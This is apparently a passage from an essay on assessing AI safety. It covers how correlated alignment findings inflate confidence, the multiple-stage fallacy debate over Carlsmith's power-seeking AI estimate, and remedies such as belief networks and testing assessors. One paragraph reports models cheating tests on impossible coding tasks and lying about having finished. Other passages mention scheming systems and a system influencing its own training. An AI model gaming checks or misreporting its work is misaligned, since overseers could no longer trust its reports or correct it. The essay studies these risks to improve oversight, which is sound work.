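The calculation is simplified in several ways. It treats the assumption as either entirely true or entirely false, and the findings as having nothing else in common. It keeps the chance of safety at 50 percent if the assumption is false, although a system that doesn't behave as the theory predicts might be more dangerous. It also keeps the probability of the assumption at 80 percent however the findings turn out, but good results can lower it. Suppose that each test passes every safe system and half of the unsafe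 ones if the assumption is true, but passes every system if the assumption is false. Ten passes should then lower the probability of the assumption to 67 percent, and the probability that the system is safe is only 83 percent.

Bowkis and colleagues list several ways findings can come to share weaknesses. AI agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes, human reviewers have biases in common, and researchers reuse one another's methods. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others don't show up even if someone compares every pair of findings. Suppose each of three tests misses a dangerous system 10 percent of the time, and any two of them both miss it 1 percent of the time, as independent tests would. If all three were independent, they would all miss it 0.1 percent of the time. But if the third test fails whenever the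 other two both do, the figures for single tests and pairs can stay the same while all three miss it 1 percent of the time.

Grading premises separately makes a shared assumption harder to notice. A grader who sees only one of the ten papers may rightly accept it as good work within its theory. Unless someone lists that theory as a premise, no grader has to judge how likely it is to be true.

One reader of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, the paper's summary on the forum LessWrong, doubted that people would become overconfident in this way. The reader expected people to give all AI-generated research less weight, because they would know that some of it was bad but not which. The main harm would then be wasted effort, since millions of papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands by human researchers would. Such distrust would be reasonable, given the developers'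 reports that Bowkis and colleagues cite. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 percent of samples.

But giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of a shared assumption. Suppose people multiplied the odds of safety by 1.25 for each finding instead of by 2. After ten findings they would be 90 percent confident of safety, which happens to be right. After forty they would be 99.99 percent confident, although the right figure would still be about 90. AI agents can produce papers quickly, so a discount that is large enough one year may be far too small the next.

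### Two objections to splitting the assessment

People could try splitting the assessment into smaller questions and answering those, as in a debate. Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections. One is that some of the smaller questions still need judgments on which experts disagree. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different and more capable system. A mistake in that judgment could invalidate every assessment that cites the experiment. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly.

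Their other objection is that existing methods can't combine the answers. The small claims form a deductive argument in the original version of debate, but each answer in a safety assessment is a probability, and people can't combine the probabilities correctly without knowing how they depend on one another. Prover-estimator debate partly meets this objection because the estimator has to specify how the subclaims are related, but developers would still have to train a good estimator.

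Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting is useful as long as people can judge each part more easily than the whole. They say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Even where it holds, the combined answer can be badly wrong. Each of the ten papers is easier to judge than whether the system is safe, but anyone who judged all ten correctly and combined those judgments as if they were independent would still underestimate the risk a hundredfold.

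The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about judging the parts. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues answer that much of that record depends on repeated attempts. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists abandoned the idea only after later experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. A developer who wrongly deploys a scheming system may not be able to correct the mistake.

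### When every premise has to be true

Treating related premises as independent can also make people too doubtful. Suppose a conclusion requires five premises, each 90 percent likely to be true.

- If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.
- If they are always true together or false together, it is 90 percent.
- If no two are ever false at once, each is false in a different 10 percent of cases, so all five are true in the remaining 50 percent.

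Graders could agree on all five probabilities and still not know where between 50 and 90 percent the answer lies. To find out, they would have to estimate how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

and so on for the other premises. When premises tend to be true together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low an answer. The ten papers produced the opposite error because any one of them would have been some evidence of safety by itself, whereas here a single false premise is enough to defeat the argument.

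*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses an argument of this kind to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070. It gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring it | 65% |
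| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically reduces how good the future can be | 95% |
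| All six | 5% |

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics say that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best a 50 percent chance of passing each. By late March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures would then have given him at most a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75 percent. A candidate who had survived four stages was probably much stronger than Silver had thought, so the later stages should have had higher probabilities from the start. Giving the last two stages 80 and 90 percent, which together roughly match the markets' figure, would have raised the original forecast to 4.5 percent.

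In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that Carlsmith made the same mistake. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near 50 percent. The conclusion then gets a probability of about 12.5 percent with three steps and about 1.6 percent with six, whatever the subject. Soares's own estimates were 77 percent for a three-premise version of the argument and 69 percent for the six-premise version, and he took the gap as a sign that he hadn't fully avoided the problem.

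Soares also showed that the answer depends on which side has to prove several things at once. He imagined an argument that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, making AI safe is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and careful. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. The chance of survival would then be 22.5 percent, so multiplying modest probabilities can make catastrophe look likely too.

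Carlsmith had expected some of this criticism. He warned in his report that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, and that adding premises may lower the answer. He again got about 5 percent with the three-premise version, which the report also includes, but he admitted that he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He called the total a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

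In his replies to Soares, he argued that some predictions do require many things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Reducing such a prediction to one or two premises would hide how unlikely it is. If one factor would make several premises true together, he would add it as a premise. For Trump's nomination, that might be "Trump is a really effective campaigner". He answered the argument about survival by saying that humanity could surely survive without meeting all three conditions.

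In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends the method more generally. He says it makes people think through the steps, and that two failed forecasts can't show whether it usually helps.

Carlsmith and Kaufman are right that multiplication isn't a fallacy, because it gives the correct answer when the conditional probabilities are correct. Soares objects that people are bad at estimating those probabilities, and that is a real weakness. To judge the fifth premise, Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. He wrote that things would be "looking dire", but still gave humanity a 60 percent chance of keeping some power. Someone who put that chance at 20 percent and agreed with everything else would get a total of about 10 percent.

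Low and high estimates for the premises gave Carlsmith totals from about 1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent. The report gives only the new total, so readers can't tell from it which premises he changed his mind about.

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put the chance that all six premises were true at 1 percent, lower than his own estimate. They gave the fifth premise 5 percent, compared with his 40, and the sixth 40 percent, compared with his 95. The sixth premise depends on how good a future without human control could be, so part of the disagreement was about values, which a reader couldn't have learned from the two totals alone.

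The same forecasters also answered a less detailed question. They gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they gave a 6 percent chance that AI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4 percent, more than twice their answer for the six premises. The longer deadline may explain the difference, so the difference isn't clear evidence that splitting lowered their estimate. Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards their view.

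A developer can make both mistakes in the same assessment, and they would not cancel out because both understate the risk. Treating the ten papers as independent makes the system look too safe, and underestimating the probabilities of a disaster's later steps makes the disaster look too unlikely.

### Mapping the links, shortening the evidence and testing the assessor

One remedy Bowkis and colleagues suggest is a *Bayesian belief network*, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have proposed for safety cases in engineering. It is a diagram with a point for each claim and an arrow wherever one claim affects the probability of another. For the ten papers, the shared assumption and the claim that the system is safe would each have arrows to every finding.

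With the diagram, assessors have to estimate only 42 probabilities: one for the assumption, one for the starting chance of safety, and four for each of the ten findings, covering each combination of whether the system is safe and whether the assumption is true. Allowing for every possible link among ten yes-or-no findings and the system's safety would take 2,047 (2¹¹ − 1). Graders could also see how much the answer would change if the assumption were 60 percent likely instead of 80. But the diagram needs so few estimates only because it leaves out most possible links. If nobody has noticed that the papers share an assumption, the diagram will have no arrows for it, and the answer will be 99.9 percent again.

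Another proposal is to have an AI agent replace a large collection of research with a few new findings that keep as much of its information as possible. People could check these findings more carefully and would have fewer links between them to work out. A second agent would test the new findings by using them to predict the conclusions of the original papers.

This might reveal a shared assumption, because stating it would help the second agent predict all ten conclusions. But the test rewards agreement with the original papers, whether or not they were right. If the persona theory is false, a summary that presents it as fact could still get full marks, so developers would also need to test the theory separately. They could instead shorten the evidence by having an agent pick the most important papers, but, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

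They also suggest testing AI agents and methods of assessment on questions with known answers, such as ones that are easy for specialists but hard for everyone else, or ones drawn from research projects that finished after the agent's training data ends. Researchers could check whether an agent predicts related events correctly as a group. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to look for.

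Tests like these look like the most useful of the remedies, because they can show that an assessor is overconfident even when nobody knows why. Suppose an assessor assigns 99.9 percent confidence to each of 100 independent answers but is wrong 10 percent of the time. It would almost certainly make at least one mistake, and probably about ten. Lower error rates are harder to detect. An assessor that is wrong 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of getting all 100 right. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and there may not be that many suitable research projects.

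Good results on past questions also can't guarantee that the links between findings will stay the same. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to influence its own training, which would make every paper that had ruled this out unreliable at once. In the LessWrong discussion, another reader compared the problem to the models banks used to price bundles of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks had estimated how often loans would fail together from years in which house prices had only risen, so the models would have passed a test on data from those years.
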